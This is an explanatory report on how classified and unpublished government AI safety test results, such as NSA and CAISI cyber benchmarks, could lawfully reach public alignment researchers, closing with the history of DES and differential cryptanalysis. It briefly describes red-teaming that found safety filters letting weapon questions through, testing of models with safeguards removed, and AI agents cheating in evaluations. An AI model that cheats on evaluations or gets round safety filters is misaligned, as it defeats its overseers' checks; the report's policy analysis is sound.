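# How safety knowledge produced under classification can reach public AI safety research

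## What makes safety knowledge secret, and how can it lawfully get out?

Safety knowledge about an artificial intelligence (AI) model covers how the model can fail or do harm and how to prevent it. Developers and universities publish a good deal of this knowledge. Governments produce more by testing advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or nuclear weapons, and they keep some of the results secret for national security reasons. Much of this testing is red-teaming, in which testers act as adversaries and try to make a system fail or do harm. The people who could use the results often work in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend.

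A tester with a security clearance might red-team a model at a government laboratory and find that its filter against questions about weapon design lets some of them through. A university alignment researcher who has spent years studying why such filters fail could probably explain this failure, but has no clearance. The tester is not allowed to share the questions or the answers with the researcher, and perhaps not even the fact that the filter failed. The failure therefore goes unexplained, and other models with the same kind of filter may have the same fault.

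Three audiences have an interest in that finding. The model's developer needs enough detail to repair the filter, and may employ a few cleared staff who can receive it. Cleared outsiders, such as national laboratory scientists, contractors and some academics, can check and work on the finding but cannot freely publish what they learn. The public is everyone else, including most alignment researchers, rival developers, foreign scientists and people who want to bypass the filter.

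### How a finding becomes secret

Most American secrets fall under *Executive Order 13526*, which President Obama signed in December 2009. It sets three levels according to the harm officials expect from a leak: Confidential for "damage" to national security, Secret for "serious damage" and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". To classify information, an official with written authority must be able to identify or describe that damage, and the information must belong to a listed category. Several categories fit AI testing, including scientific matters relating to national security, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, and weapons of mass destruction. Officials who have significant doubt about the need for secrecy should not classify the information, and if they are in doubt about the level, they should choose the lower one.

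The order is still in force. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises classification, treated it as the governing text in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026). ISOO was still issuing guidance on classified information in late September.

To be classified, information must also be owned or controlled by the government, or produced by or for it. Test results that an AI developer's own staff obtain without government material ordinarily fall outside the order. That changes once the developer works under a government contract. A contractor or grantee who believes that a new result needs classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.

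Secrecy then spreads by derivative classification. Anyone who summarises, paraphrases or extracts classified material must carry its markings into the new document, along with the latest declassification date among the sources. The writer needs no authority to classify because the original decision still applies. Staff also take markings from classification guides, the manuals that list what to keep secret on a given subject. There were more than two thousand of these guides when Obama signed the executive order, according to *New Executive Order* by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group. The National Security Agency (NSA) administers the classified benchmark, a test of AI models' cyber abilities, under a June 2026 order, as the law firm Ropes & Gray explained in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). A paper that restated secret results from the benchmark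 would inherit their classification. A cleared researcher's explanation of the failed filter would also be classified wherever it repeated the classified details.

Nuclear weapons information falls under a separate and stricter law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Under the Act, Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, without anyone deciding to classify it, until officials declassify it. Officials have long interpreted the category to include private work that no agency commissioned. The 2009 order expressly leaves Restricted Data to the Act, so the order's time limits on secrecy do not apply to it. If the questions that beat the filter contain Restricted Data, they will not be declassified automatically with age.

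Britain classifies information as Official, Secret or Top Secret under a government policy that, unlike America's, sets no fixed expiry dates. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes damaging disclosures by officials and contractors a crime. Apart from freedom of information requests, the public has no general right to demand a declassification review. Old papers mostly become public when departments transfer them to the National Archives, normally after 20 years. Findings that Britain shares with the US government in confidence keep at least equivalent protection there, and American officials must presume that leaking them would do damage. This would apply to results shared in confidence by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models.

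### The lawful exits

**Declassification by age.** The slowest way for a finding to become public is for its classification to expire. The official who classifies it must set a date or event at which secrecy ends. If no earlier one can be determined, the term is ten years, or up to 25 if the official judges the matter sensitive enough. A finding classified this month would open in December 2036 under the ten-year term and in December 2051 under the 25-year maximum. Either date would be of little help in repairing the affected model, which its developer will probably have retired long before.

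Even the 25-year limit has exceptions. Records of permanent historical value are automatically declassified at the end of the 25th year, whether or not anybody has reviewed them, but an agency head may propose to exempt information that would help in making weapons of mass destruction, impair American code systems or reveal current vulnerabilities relating to national security. An interagency panel rules on the exemptions. ISOO (2026) published the latest list in August, with separate entries for exemptions at 25, 50 and 75 years. A weakness in a 2026 model will hardly count as a current vulnerability in 2051, but a question that helps someone make a weapon today might still be useful for that purpose then.

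**Declassification on review.** The person who classified a finding, a successor, or a supervisor with the right authority can declassify it at any time, and must do so once it no longer meets the standard for secrecy. In exceptional cases, an agency head or senior official may also release information that still meets the standard, on the ground that the public interest outweighs the expected damage. This public-interest provision is the most promising one in the order for an urgent safety finding, but it is discretionary, and no outsider can compel its use.

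People outside government can ask for a review, but they must describe the document well enough for the agency to find it. That is hard for a test nobody has announced, and the agency may refuse to confirm or deny that the records exist if their existence is itself secret. Intelligence agencies, including the NSA, need not consider requests from organisations or from foreigners living abroad, which excludes many alignment researchers. The agency that produced the document decides first, and a requester who loses can appeal to the interagency panel. In August 2026 ISOO said the panel had a backlog of over 1,200 appeals, more than half of which were there because an agency had missed its own deadline.

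The cleared tester is in a better position than the researcher, partly because the tester knows exactly which document to name. Anyone with lawful access may challenge a marking they believe in good faith is wrong. Under the 2009 White House order, agencies must encourage such challenges, protect challengers from retribution and provide an impartial review. Challengers can also appeal to the panel, where their cases join the same queue.

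**Tear-line versions.** Often only a small part of a report is secret. A tear line marks the point in a secret report below which a version with sources and methods removed may go to a wider audience. The order requires the same practice, though it does not use the term. Whoever classifies a document, originally or derivatively, must "whenever practicable" put the secret portion in an addendum or prepare a version at the lowest possible level, unclassified if that can be done. Agencies must also mark each portion of a document as secret or not.

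This can be the fastest way out, because the people writing the report can decide what to release as they write. The laboratory might state in the open text that long conversations weakened the filter, and keep the weapon questions in the addendum. But the phrase "whenever practicable" leaves the judgement to staff who face more trouble for releasing too much than for releasing too little. Officials may also classify a collection of harmless facts if together they reveal a secret that none reveals alone, so ten innocuous tear lines about one model could be classified as a set.

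**Controlled unclassified information** is government information that is not classified but still cannot be freely published. Executive Order 13556 of 2010 gave it a single set of rules, which ISOO (2026) restated in September 2026. Agencies must mark the information, protect it, name a date or event at which control ends, and hear challenges to its status. ISOO issued another notice on 4 November, so the programme is active, but adoption has been slow. UCOR, an Energy Department contractor, set 1 September 2026 as its date for moving to the new markings, almost 16 years after the order.

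Once an agency has declassified a finding or separated out the unclassified part, it can choose to use this category without a waiting period. The recipient needs no clearance, and the regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile binds people outside government only through agreements they sign. This suits a developer, who wants to repair a filter and doesn't need to publish, better than a university researcher, who must accept limits on what the resulting paper can contain.

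**Clearing the recipient.** The government can also keep the information classified and give a researcher access to it. Access requires a favourable decision on eligibility from an agency head or delegate, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. To establish a need to know, officials must determine that the person requires the specific information to perform or assist in "a lawful and authorized governmental function". Even the person best qualified to explain a failure does not meet this test unless an agency wants the explanation. Agencies must also establish the need for access before they start the paperwork, so a researcher cannot get cleared first and look for a project later.

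Getting a security clearance takes months. The fastest 90% of cases took an average of 92 days for Secret and 205 for Top Secret, according to *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees reform of government vetting. Averages over all cases are longer. ClearanceJobs, a news site about security clearances, reported 243 days for Top Secret, including 97 for the investigation and 126 for the decision that follows. For Secret, the investigation took 59 days and the decision 117. The council's *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026) presented faster background checks as the best in over a decade, but these shorten only the investigation, which takes less time than the decision.

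An agency head may disclose classified information to people without clearances when an imminent threat to life or the defence of the homeland requires it, but the information stays classified afterwards. The order also allows a waiver of need-to-know for historians but has no similar waiver for scientists.

A researcher with access who wants to publish must usually first submit the manuscript for **pre-publication review** under the nondisclosure agreement. The agency decides what must be removed. The 2009 order sets no deadline for this review, and it excludes manuscripts under review from both the challenge procedure and the public's right to request declassification. An author who thinks the cuts are excessive therefore cannot use either route to take the manuscript to the interagency panel. This is a real drawback of getting cleared for an alignment researcher, because the obligation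 may also cover later papers on related subjects.

### What officials may not keep secret

Section 1.7 of the order bars officials from classifying information, or keeping it classified, to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to spare a person or agency embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that doesn't need protection. If the filter failed, an agency that had praised it could not lawfully classify that fact to avoid embarrassment. The agency could lawfully classify it if disclosure would help somebody build a weapon, but outsiders could not tell the two cases apart.

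The executive branch enforces the order itself. ISOO's director can require an agency to declassify information classified in violation of the order, though the agency can appeal to the President. Officials who knowingly or negligently misuse classification face penalties up to dismissal. But the order gives private individuals no right they can enforce in court, and the people best placed to notice an abuse are those who already have access to the information.

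The same section bars the classification of basic scientific research information "not clearly related to the national security". Work on why filters fail in general would seem to qualify as basic research. But the order also allows officials to classify scientific matters relating to national security, and those officials decide whether the research is "clearly" related to it.

An older directive gives university research stronger protection. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), known as NSDD-189, responded to Cold War fears that Soviet-bloc spies were taking research from American laboratories. A National Academy of Sciences study had found that universities and open scientific exchange accounted for only a little of the leakage. President Reagan's directive therefore said that the products of fundamental research,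 meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control of federally funded research, agencies must use classification. They must consider whether to classify the work before they award a grant and review the question periodically afterwards. If they don't classify it, they may not restrict its conduct or reporting, except as statutes provide.

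Later administrations have kept the rule. As national security adviser, Rice confirmed that it would remain in effect in *Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD 189* (2001). In a memorandum described in FAS's *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research* (2008), the Pentagon told defence agencies to stop placing security restrictions on unclassified fundamental research. The Department of War's *Component Decision Matrix to Inform Fundamental Research Proposal Mitigation Decisions* (2026) still uses the directive's definition of fundamental research. The department released the matrix on 9 March, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix* (2026). The matrix also bars funding for research with listed foreign institutions, so the government now controls the choice of partners in open research more tightly than the release of results.

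Critics doubted the protection from the start. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole. The directive's exception for statutes is wide, since it leaves export controls and the Atomic Energy Act untouched. The directive also covers only federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories, which leaves out much of the safety research that AI companies pay for themselves. Within those limits, it still helps researchers without clearances. If one of them, on an unclassified federal grant, discovers the filter's weakness independently and without Restricted Data, the funding agency has no general power to stop the paper merely because a government laboratory found the same weakness first.

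## What do governments now test in secret, and what do they publish?

American officials test AI models in secret mainly to learn how useful they would be to an attacker. The NSA's classified benchmark measures how well a model can hack. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear knowledge. The civilian testing body, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), can now also test in classified facilities. It began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

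### How testing moved into classified settings

In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute at NIST set up a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), with specialists from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and other agencies. NIST's staff knew how to measure AI systems but needed the specialists' knowledge of what a weapon designer or a state hacker would find useful. The taskforce also brought people with classified knowledge into a civilian institute's work. Under the rules on derivative classification, any report that restates that knowledge is classified too.

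The institute had gained access to unreleased models earlier that year through agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements let NIST examine each company's major new models before and after release but did not provide for public transparency about the testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Outsiders therefore had to rely on what the institute and the two companies chose to disclose.

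On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards, the measures that stop or detect harmful use. This helps with elicitation, or drawing out a model's full ability, because the model no longer refuses the questions that matter most. It also makes the results more sensitive, since they describe a version that ordinary customers cannot use. Experts from across government can take part and give feedback through TRAINS, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

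The intelligence agencies also wanted to evaluate models. In May the *Washington Post* reported that they and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should do it (cited in Nextgov/FCW, *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role*, 2026). Trump's order of 2 June gave the NSA the lead, at least on hacking.

### What section 3 of Executive Order 14409 provides

The order appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August, to build a secret test and a voluntary scheme for developers. The departments are the Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA), and Homeland Security (through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA). NIST, CAISI's parent, has only a consulting role.

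The classified benchmark covers only "advanced cyber capabilities". Officials must also set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes this determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The order does not define the threshold. The Congressional Research Service also found it unclear what resources the agencies would have to build the benchmark and which organisations should do the technical work.

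Under the voluntary scheme, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Confidentiality and intellectual property terms protect the developer during that time. The developer and the government then choose the partners together, and the partners get early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Section 3 rules out any mandatory licence or permit for new models. A separate part of the order set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws.

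Section 3 gives outside researchers one chance of access. The departments are to develop the benchmark while "sharing such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The order does not specify who decides what is appropriate. Grammatically, the duty to share belongs to all three departments. The next sentence gives the NSA's director "such a determination", which most naturally means the decision that a model is covered. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, read the order more broadly, as letting the director decide when to share. His office published the letter in which he did so in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text does not plainly support his reading, but the practical result may be much the same, because under the 2009 order on classification, the agency that classified an assessment controls its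 release.

Sharing also reaches fewer people than publishing, because researchers without clearances can receive a classified assessment only if someone declassifies it or writes a tear-line version. Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that even the company that built the model may not learn the assessment's result. Researchers who receive nothing cannot sue under the order, because its final section rules out any enforceable right.

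Even a generous reading of the clause would not give alignment researchers what they want, because the benchmark measures how well a model hacks, and they mostly need to know why a model misbehaves or why a safeguard fails. The Congressional Research Service described the order as part of a wider shift in federal policy from AI safety, in the sense of building human values into systems, to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

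### The publication halt

A week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the *Journal*'s account, which relied on unnamed sources. The instruction came amid concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI would continue to test models and work with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman told the *Journal* only that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

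CAISI had published little of its testing even before June. NIST said in its May announcement that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers, including some of models that were still unreleased. Most of these evaluations never became public. NIST's pages show at least five published evaluations of named models or groups of models before the halt, and three more items afterwards.

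| Date of test or report | Model | Developer | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Anthropic, US | Joint test with UK AISI before release |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI, US | Joint test with UK AISI before release |
| September 2025 | Several models | DeepSeek, China | Compared with US models |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI, China | Most capable Chinese model at its release |
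| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China | About eight months behind leading US models |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China | Published after the halt |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | Joint preliminary findings with UK AISI |
| After 14 August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | Published after the halt |

The two joint tests on NIST's older list of publications are the only evaluations devoted to American models. Every later evaluation in the table concerns a Chinese model, including CAISI's studies of Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4, the latter described in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Reports devoted to American models therefore stopped about eighteen months before officials asked for a pause.

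Contracts may be part of the explanation. American companies give CAISI their unreleased models under negotiated agreements, but most of the Chinese models in the table are open-weight, meaning their developers have released the internal parameters for anyone to download. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers.

CAISI also published work on methods, which may be more useful to other testers than a score. NIST invited comments until the end of March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its draft guidance for making test results valid and reproducible. CAISI's research blog discussed how AI agents cheat in evaluations.

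### What came out after the halt

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July but gives the developer's market value as of 17 July, so CAISI finished it more than five weeks after the *Journal*'s story. It includes results from ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 vulnerabilities in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome. Each model receives a vulnerable copy of the engine and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the milestones, compared with 38.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

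CAISI had tested the three American models with their system-level safeguards switched off. So it was still publishing official measurements of how well American models can hack, as comparison figures in a report on a Chinese model.

On 23 July, a week after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, CAISI and its British counterpart published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested the model on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench it never managed to run code of its choosing, which the strongest models did on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting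 any of these tasks.

Representative Ro Khanna cited the Kimi K3 findings in a 13 August letter to Lutnick, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026). He was concerned that CAISI had reportedly stopped releasing findings on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, although the administration's AI Action Plan had told it to study the question and publish the results "as appropriate". The GLM-5.2 assessment supports this, with chapters on general ability, hacking, agent security and safeguards but none on censorship. Khanna also asked about reports that CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies, and requested answers by 1 September.

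The *Journal*'s sources may have been describing a short pause, or one that never applied to Chinese models. Either reading fits what CAISI published afterwards.

### The August framework and the NSA's part in it

The White House said it had completed the voluntary framework by the August deadline. Officials discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. The Spectator's *America's lead over China in the AI race is fragile* dates the discussion to 4 August and calls the framework "largely classified". Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* reports that the administration did not release the framework, identify the models it was likely to cover or explain when testing would begin.

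*Politico* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reviewed a draft of the framework and sent joint comments, and that the White House had accepted their request to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a model, without government interference. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers resented having to work with rules they could not read. In September the government gave 132 pages of records to Protect Democracy, an advocacy group that had sued for the policy. The records revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

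The framework did not initially cover open-weight models. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, says WIRED reported on 12 August that the White House planned to include them once they reached the frontier. The group cited UK AISI's finding that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in 2025.

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference on 27 August, "We want access to all the models", but did not name any company involved. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* cautioned that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operating or that companies had begun to supply models through it. "Access" could also mean anything from using a company's ordinary service to testing an unreleased system.

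The NSA uses these models as well as testing them. According to Defense One, the *New York Times* had reported that the agency was experimenting with Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model could identify weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. When the NSA finds that a model is unusually good at hacking, it may therefore want to use the model itself, which gives it a reason for secrecy that CAISI does not have.

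### CAISI in November 2026

By November CAISI was in a weak position. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that it was allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Collin Burns had lasted four days as director in April, Chris Fall had resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST was standing in until a permanent leader was found. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Some critics worried that the White House might now have findings changed or toned down to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

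The story also went too far in stating that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. NIST's list of the centre's output includes the July reports, the item on GLM-5.3 and a set of practices for handling incidents during training and testing, but no new report devoted to an American model. On 24 November, after the story appeared, CAISI asked for comments on draft guidance for uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. The public has until 22 February 2027 to respond, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

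CAISI's formal mandate has not shrunk to match. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI's tasks still include leading "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. When CAISI withholds such results, it often does so for reasons other than classification.

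### The case for secrecy and the case against it

Anyone who can read a test can prepare for it. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticises the order but acknowledges that an adversary who knew the contents of the NSA's benchmark could work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. A detailed test of hacking skill would also give malicious developers a guide to improving their own systems. A model trained on the questions will get an inflated score.

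CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 offers some evidence for that last worry. GLM-5.2 trailed Claude Opus 4.8 by 12 points on SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public test of software engineering (75.3% to 87.1%), and by 19 points on PortBench, a software test that CAISI has never released (41.7% to 60.7%). The tests measure different skills, so the wider gap doesn't prove that GLM-5.2 had seen the public questions. But CAISI gave more weight to its unpublished test when it disputed the developer's claim that GLM-5.2 came close to Anthropic's best models at coding.

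This is a much better argument for hiding questions than for hiding results. Agencies can also restrict access to tests without classifying them. CAISI published the PortBench scores and a description of what the test measures, but not the tasks. It did the same with a private set of 30 plainly malicious requests for help with hacking, reporting that GLM-5.2 refused most of them. NIST is also launching what its news page calls a "sequestered testbed", a closed-off environment where researchers will be able to run evaluations.

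Defenders of secrecy could fairly argue that the government should not publish the exact threshold for a covered model, because a developer could then train a model to score just below it. That argument does not justify withholding a general description of the kinds of task in the benchmark, or how often models pass.

Jake Taylor, who established the centre at NIST, argued in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that the safety benchmarks themselves, not just the scores, should be public and interpretable, because the ability to check AI systems is falling behind what they can do. Public tests let anyone check a result, but the SWE-Bench scores suggest that public tests lose their value faster than hidden ones.

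Hickok, who leads research at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objected chiefly to the lack of outside oversight. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress, and it gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, the congressional auditor. Academics, journalists, small companies and many of the security staff who protect critical infrastructure cannot learn where the threshold lies or whether officials apply it consistently. Hickok contrasted this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where the government publishes at least some of its criteria and keeps records that outsiders can eventually review.

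The comparison is imperfect, because a published crash test does not help anyone cause a crash. Hickok also expected freedom of information requests to yield nothing, but Protect Democracy has since obtained a little through them, in 132 pages of records. The rest of the criticism stands, because an unclassified summary for Congress can be written without including any test questions.

Officials can also defend the scheme as voluntary, since a company can decline to hand over its model. But Christopher Koopman, head of the technology policy group the Abundance Institute, argued in a post that Breaking Defense quoted that a company cannot decline the label, which the NSA assigns using "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The label brings no legal penalty under the order, but Campus Technology noted that the government has leverage through contracts, research funding and export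 controls. A secret label matters more to a company that has already seen the administration require Anthropic to suspend access to one advanced model, as the Congressional Research Service recorded.

In his letter of 30 June, Budd argued on competitive grounds that CAISI's open findings benefit American developers and benchmark makers, and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He accepted the NSA's role and asked only that CAISI publish "to the extent possible". The reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which appeared within a month, met the part of his request that concerned China but did less for American researchers who study American models.

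Five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, wrote to senior officials on 3 August. They asked for a public framework with a sound technical basis, and for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They argued that unpredictable domestic restrictions could push businesses and foreign governments towards Chinese models. They also asked how officials would decide that a model was a security risk, which agencies would take part, whether independent experts would have a role and how a developer could appeal. Officials might reasonably put part of the first answer in the annex, since it concerns the test itself. The other three questions are about procedure, and publishing the answers seems unlikely to help an adversary train a model to pass the test.

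### What Britain publishes

UK AISI has tested advanced models since November 2023 and publishes much more about them, though not everything. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the first public analysis of trends across all that testing, reported that models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks half of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. When UK AISI released results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in July 2026, it also cited internal tests from 2025, so some of its findings stay internal for months before it publishes them.

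UK AISI and CAISI's joint report on Kimi K3 gave the kind of results that the NSA's benchmark is presumably meant to produce. In earlier tests, four publicly released closed models had completed "The Last Ones", the most capable of them in six and seven of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average.

The two institutes also gave reasons to interpret the result cautiously. No defenders were watching the simulated network, the models were not penalized for actions that would set off security alerts, and the network's builders had deliberately included a path for the attack. These details let outside researchers judge, without a copy of the attack, how far the result applies to a real company.

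The NSA could object that its benchmark may draw on intelligence about real targets or on unfixed flaws, whereas "The Last Ones" is fictional. That would justify keeping the tasks secret. The case for withholding a pass rate depends on how much the rate reveals about the tasks, and a single percentage usually reveals little.

### Findings withheld without classification

An agency can also keep a finding from researchers by not publishing it. In October 2024, NIST and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran a red-teaming exercise at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Over two days, a few dozen researchers attacked several AI systems and found 139 new ways to make them misbehave, for example by leaking personal data or producing misinformation. They also found which parts of NIST's risk framework were too vague for testers to use. NIST never published the report on the exercise. WIRED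 revealed the exercise in August 2025, and its sources said NIST had held back this report and several other AI documents for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration.

None of the 139 failures was classified. The participants did not need clearances, and some of them described the exercise to WIRED. But developers of similar systems could not look up the failures and fix them, and other testers could not learn where the framework had not worked well for its users.

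An unclassified report that an agency never publishes is in one respect harder to obtain than a classified one, because the challenges, reviews and expiry dates in the 2009 order do not apply to it. People can still request it under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act lets agencies withhold drafts as part of their internal deliberations. The limits on what officials may classify also do not apply to the pause that officials reportedly imposed on CAISI in June 2026, because it is an instruction about publishing.

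## What did public researchers gain and lose when cryptography was secret?

Cryptography, the science of protecting information with codes and ciphers, went through a similar conflict decades before AI did. In the early 1970s the NSA and its British counterpart, Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), employed most of the people who did advanced work on ciphers, and little of that work reached universities. Academics and companies then built a public field. They rediscovered some of what the agencies knew, part of which insiders later admitted. In several cases we can now tell when insiders knew something, when outsiders worked it out, and how users and researchers fared in between.

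### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, NIST's predecessor, invited designs for a cipher that federal agencies, banks and other businesses could use for sensitive but unclassified data. IBM submitted one in 1974. The bureau had little expertise in ciphers, so it asked the NSA to evaluate the design, and in 1977 it adopted the result as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

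DES encrypts 64-bit blocks with a 56-bit key. It splits each block into halves and puts them through 16 rounds. Each round mixes one half with some of the key bits, runs the result through eight substitution tables, called S-boxes, and combines the output with the other half. Each S-box replaces six bits with four. An attacker could undo all the other operations with simple algebra, so the cipher's strength depends heavily on the values in the S-boxes.

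The bureau published the tables but not the reasons for choosing those values. Some academics suspected that the NSA had slipped in a weakness that only it could use. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University also objected that the key was too short, and estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day. The Senate's intelligence committee investigated and concluded in 1978 that the NSA had not tampered with the design. Its public summary omitted the design rules, so critics could not check the conclusion.

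In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, of the Weizmann Institute in Israel, presented a new attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker must be able to choose messages and obtain their encryptions under the unknown key.

1. The attacker chooses pairs of messages that differ in particular bits. Mixing in the key leaves this difference unchanged, because both messages get the same key bits.
2. The tables do change the difference, but not evenly. For a given difference going in, some differences come out more often than others, and the attacker can work out how often from the published tables.
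3. The attacker links the likeliest changes from round to round. This gives a prediction of the difference near the end of the cipher, with a known probability of being right.
4. The attacker encrypts many pairs and tests guesses at the key bits in the final rounds. Wrong guesses agree with the prediction about as often as chance would have it. The right guess agrees more often and eventually stands out.

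The best pattern that Biham and Shamir found for DES survives two rounds with a probability of about 1 in 234. The full attack needs it to survive 13 rounds. Every other round lets the pattern through for certain, which leaves six rounds to chance, so the overall probability is (1/234)⁶, or roughly 1 in 2⁴⁷. The version they published in 1992 therefore needs 2⁴⁷ chosen messages. Trying keys one by one takes 2⁵⁵ attempts on average, so the attack was in theory about 256 times faster. But the victim would have to encrypt about 140 trillion blocks for the attacker under one key, which is more than a petabyte of text, so a real attacker was unlikely to use it.

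DES came surprisingly close to withstanding differential cryptanalysis. Biham and Shamir could break an eight-round version in a few minutes on a personal computer, and found that small changes to its tables made the full cipher much weaker. They suspected that the unpublished design rules mattered a great deal.

Don Coppersmith, a member of IBM's design team, confirmed this in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development* in 1994. The team had known of the attack by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. One of its rules was that two inputs differing in a single bit must produce outputs differing in at least two. Another limited how predictable a table could be by requiring that, for any input difference, at most eight of the 32 possible pairs produce the same output difference. IBM had discussed publication with the NSA and decided against it. Publishing the rules would have revealed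 the attack, which worked against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries.

According to an internal history that the NSA later declassified, the agency helped IBM strengthen the tables but also pressed for a 48-bit key when IBM wanted 64 bits. They settled on 56. Without knowing the tables' purpose, the critics had misjudged them, but they were right about the key length, which was public. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days.

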